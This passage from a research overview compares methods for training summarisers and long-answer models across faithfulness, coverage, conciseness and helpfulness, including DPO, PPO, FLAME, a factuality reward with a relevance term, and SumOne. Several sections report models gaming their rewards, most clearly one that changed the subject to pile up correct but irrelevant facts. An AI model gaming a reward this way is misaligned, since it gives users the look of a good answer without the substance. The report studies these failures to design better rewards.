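The evidence on length is weaker because the comparison did not hold length constant. A model can raise its conciseness score by packing more into each sentence. The automatic evaluation also took its key facts from the datasets' reference summaries, which for how-to articles average under seven words and 1.4 key facts. A useful sentence lowers the score if the reference left out what it covers. That may be why the untrained model scored only 45% for conciseness in the automatic evaluation but 78% when people rated it using a different list of key facts.

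### DPO compared with other training

Song and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the best of the 13 summaries of each document. Its summaries then scored lower than those of the DPO-trained model on automatic measures of faithfulness (89.4% against 93.1%), coverage (55.1% against 61.4%) and conciseness (57.2% against 65.9%).

Imitation also increased copying. The researchers measured the shares of a summary's single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences that do not appear in the source, and averaged the three. This average fell from 69.6% to 58.8% with imitation, but only to 69.1% with DPO. Copying therefore can't explain DPO's gain in faithfulness. The researchers suggest that imitation trains the model on only one acceptable summary of each document, whereas DPO can train it on several.

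Training with PPO on the same feedback lowered all three scores. The researchers blame the separate reward model, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.781 with the larger Llama model's. The run was also five times as long as the DPO run. Training that long against an imperfect reward model could have caused over-optimisation, although the final scores alone can't confirm this.

### The trade-off among the trained models

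Song and colleagues then trained a model on each quality alone. The table gives the automatic scores and their equal-weight average.

| Training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% | 63.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% | 64.1% |
| Conciseness only | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
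| All three, DPO | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 73.5% |
| All three, KTO | 80.9% | 59.3% | 78.8% | 73.0% |

The model trained on all three qualities with DPO beat the untrained model on each of them, so it did more than trade one quality for another. But the untrained model had a lot of room to improve, since fewer than half of its sentences contained a key fact. The trade-off remains among the trained models. Compared with the model trained only for faithfulness, the DPO model scored 3.7 points higher on coverage, but 1.1 points lower on faithfulness and 2.7 points lower on conciseness.

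The average is a poor guide to which model is best. It is highest for the model trained only on conciseness, which lost 9 points of coverage. KTO, which learns from summaries labelled good or bad rather than from pairs, has nearly the same average as DPO, but its summaries were less faithful than the untrained model's.

### Blending separate models at the end

Researchers had tried combining separately learned qualities before. In 2023, work on fine-grained feedback trained a separate reward model for each of several kinds of error in long answers and added up their scores. Rewarded soups, a method from the same year, instead trains one policy per reward and averages the policies' parameters:

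$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the policy trained on reward $i$. A developer can then change the weights without training again, which would make it cheap to give different readers different summarisers.

Song and colleagues tested this kind of averaging on their three single-quality models. The blend scored 90.2% for faithfulness, 60.8% for coverage and 59.1% for conciseness. It did better than the untrained model on all three, but worse than the model trained on all three qualities together. They tried only one blend, so the result doesn't show how well other weights would work.

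### Helpfulness training that added false claims

Two studies show what happens when the reward leaves out a quality. They cover question answering and general instructions, not summarisation, and their models had to rely on memory.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on pairs labelled for helpfulness. Its answers to general instructions became 64% longer and its biographies 22% longer. They then added pairs labelled for factual accuracy. The full FLAME method also changes the supervised training before DPO by training the model to answer factual questions from its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones, because the human-written answers can teach it to make claims about things it hasn't learned.

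| Training | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct | Win rate on general instructions against helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Helpfulness pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Full FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

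Helpfulness training added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones to the average biography. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced the number of false facts but improved helpfulness less than training on helpfulness pairs did. Full FLAME produced more correct facts and fewer false ones than helpfulness training, with a similar win rate.

Lin and colleagues also tried building the factuality pairs from a weighted sum of the helpfulness and accuracy scores. The share of correct facts barely changed (45.1% against 44.9%), and the win rate was slightly lower.

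All these results come from automatic judges, and an independent attempt to repeat them only partly succeeded. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the 70-billion-parameter models. The factuality score for biographies was 54.2%, higher than in the original paper, but the win rate was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. They had to replace a judge and reward models that were unavailable, which may explain some of the difference. So far, FLAME's gain in accuracy has held up better than its claim not to reduce helpfulness.

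### Adding detail and relevance to precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put several qualities into one reward for long answers. When they had rewarded only factual accuracy, the model learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. Their reward for an answer in the correct format is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

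where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that web searches support. The first term is close to precision and the second rewards detail. The third is worth $\mu$ points if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model.

The third term is there because a model can raise the other two by changing the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details of his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

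The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
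| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims. It also gave by far the lowest win rate, because many of the claims were only loosely related to the question. Without the win rate, this would look like the best result in the table. Adding the relevance term corrected the problem but slightly lowered precision. Chen and colleagues chose the version with no weight on detail as their main model.

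Even the precision reward increased the number of supported claims, which seems to contradict the warning about short answers. The formula helps explain this, because an answer with one correct claim and no others earns $1/2$, while an answer with nine earns $9/10$. Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term therefore favours longer answers when precision is equal.

Among the versions with a relevance term, the trade-off returns as the weight on detail rises. Raising that weight from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones to the average answer and lowered the win rate by 8.7 points.

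The evaluation was partly independent of the reward. Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and testing, but they checked claims with the same method, VeriScore, in both stages. They did not match answers for length or have people judge the results.

Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Their run had only a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve.

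They also found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. About 36% of this model's biographies contained at least one such claim, similar to other methods that produced long answers. These counts are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with the automatic relevance judge on only 55% of the claims it rejected.

### Rebuilding the source from the summary

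Another approach tests whether the summary preserves the source's content, rather than scoring qualities one by one. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise the work histories of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as web research or programming. The agent reads the summary instead of the full history.

In training, the researchers divide a history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. A second model, which stays fixed, tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text. A judge compares each rebuilt block with the original, and the reward is

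$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $r_i$ is the share of block $i$ that the second model recovered, and $p_i$ is the share of its reconstruction that is correct. $|S|$ is the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that worked best, a summary of maximum length loses 0.1 points. Halving its length reduces the penalty by 0.05 points, which is worthwhile only if recovery and correctness together fall by less than 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the agent's score fell from 0.48 to 0.45 on a web research test and from 0.47 to 0.38 on a separate memory test.

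The evaluation measured whether agents could still do their tasks, which the reward did not include. "Text kept" is the length of the summaries as a share of the history they replaced.

| What the agent read | Web research score | Text kept | Programming tasks solved | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Summary by the same 2B model, untrained | 0.29 | 8% | 51% | 23% |
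| Summary by CoMem | 0.32 | 12% | 57% | 28% |
| Summary by SumOne | 0.48 | 10% | 59% | 31% |

CoMem is a rival summariser trained on how an agent behaves after reading the summary. On web research, SumOne did much better than CoMem with less text, which is good evidence of a real improvement. On programming, SumOne kept the most text of the three summarisers, so its small lead there may come from length.

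Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model with a judge's overall rating of each summary instead of the reconstruction score. They kept the length penalty. The web research score was 0.41 and the share of programming tasks solved was 54%, both lower than with the reconstruction score.

No people judged these summaries, and human readers may need something different. The reward increases with any detail that helps rebuild a hidden block, even an unimportant one. An agent might need an exact file name 50 steps later, but someone reading a summary of a council report rarely needs every figure in it.

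### Who should choose the weights

At present developers mostly choose the weights, and their methods vary. Song and colleagues weighted their three qualities equally. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds terms for general quality and length to a reward for factual accuracy in long answers.

In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined a score for matching the sources' topics with a score for keeping to a target length. They divided each weight by the standard deviation of its score to keep the score with the wider spread from dominating, then doubled the weight on topics because that worked best on their development data. Weighting the scores this way makes training more stable, but it can't show how much coverage a reader would give up for a shorter text. A summary can also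 match the sources' topics and still get the facts wrong.

Readers can better choose the length and level of detail because they know what they need the summary for. Li and colleagues allow for this by making the target length adjustable. Chen and colleagues consider two of their settings reasonable, depending on whether someone prefers directly relevant answers or more detailed ones.

Readers can see when a summary is too long, but they have to check the source to know whether a claim is false. It therefore makes sense for the summariser's provider to set a minimum standard of faithfulness and for readers to choose among summaries that meet it. A hospital could set a stricter minimum than a news app. In the bus-lane example, a rule against unsupported claims would reject Summary B however many key facts it covered, provided the checker enforcing the rule caught the unsupported claim.

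Even with such a rule, no single setting would suit every reader. Without its false sentence, Summary B would score 1.0 on all three qualities and match or beat Summary A under any weights. A councillor deciding on the second lane would agree with that ranking, but a passenger who only wants to know whether the bus is faster needs just the first two facts. For that passenger, Summary A gets full marks for coverage and conciseness, while half the sentences in the corrected Summary B are unnecessary. Changing the weights can't resolve this because the two readers need different facts, so the summariser would have to know who the summary is for.
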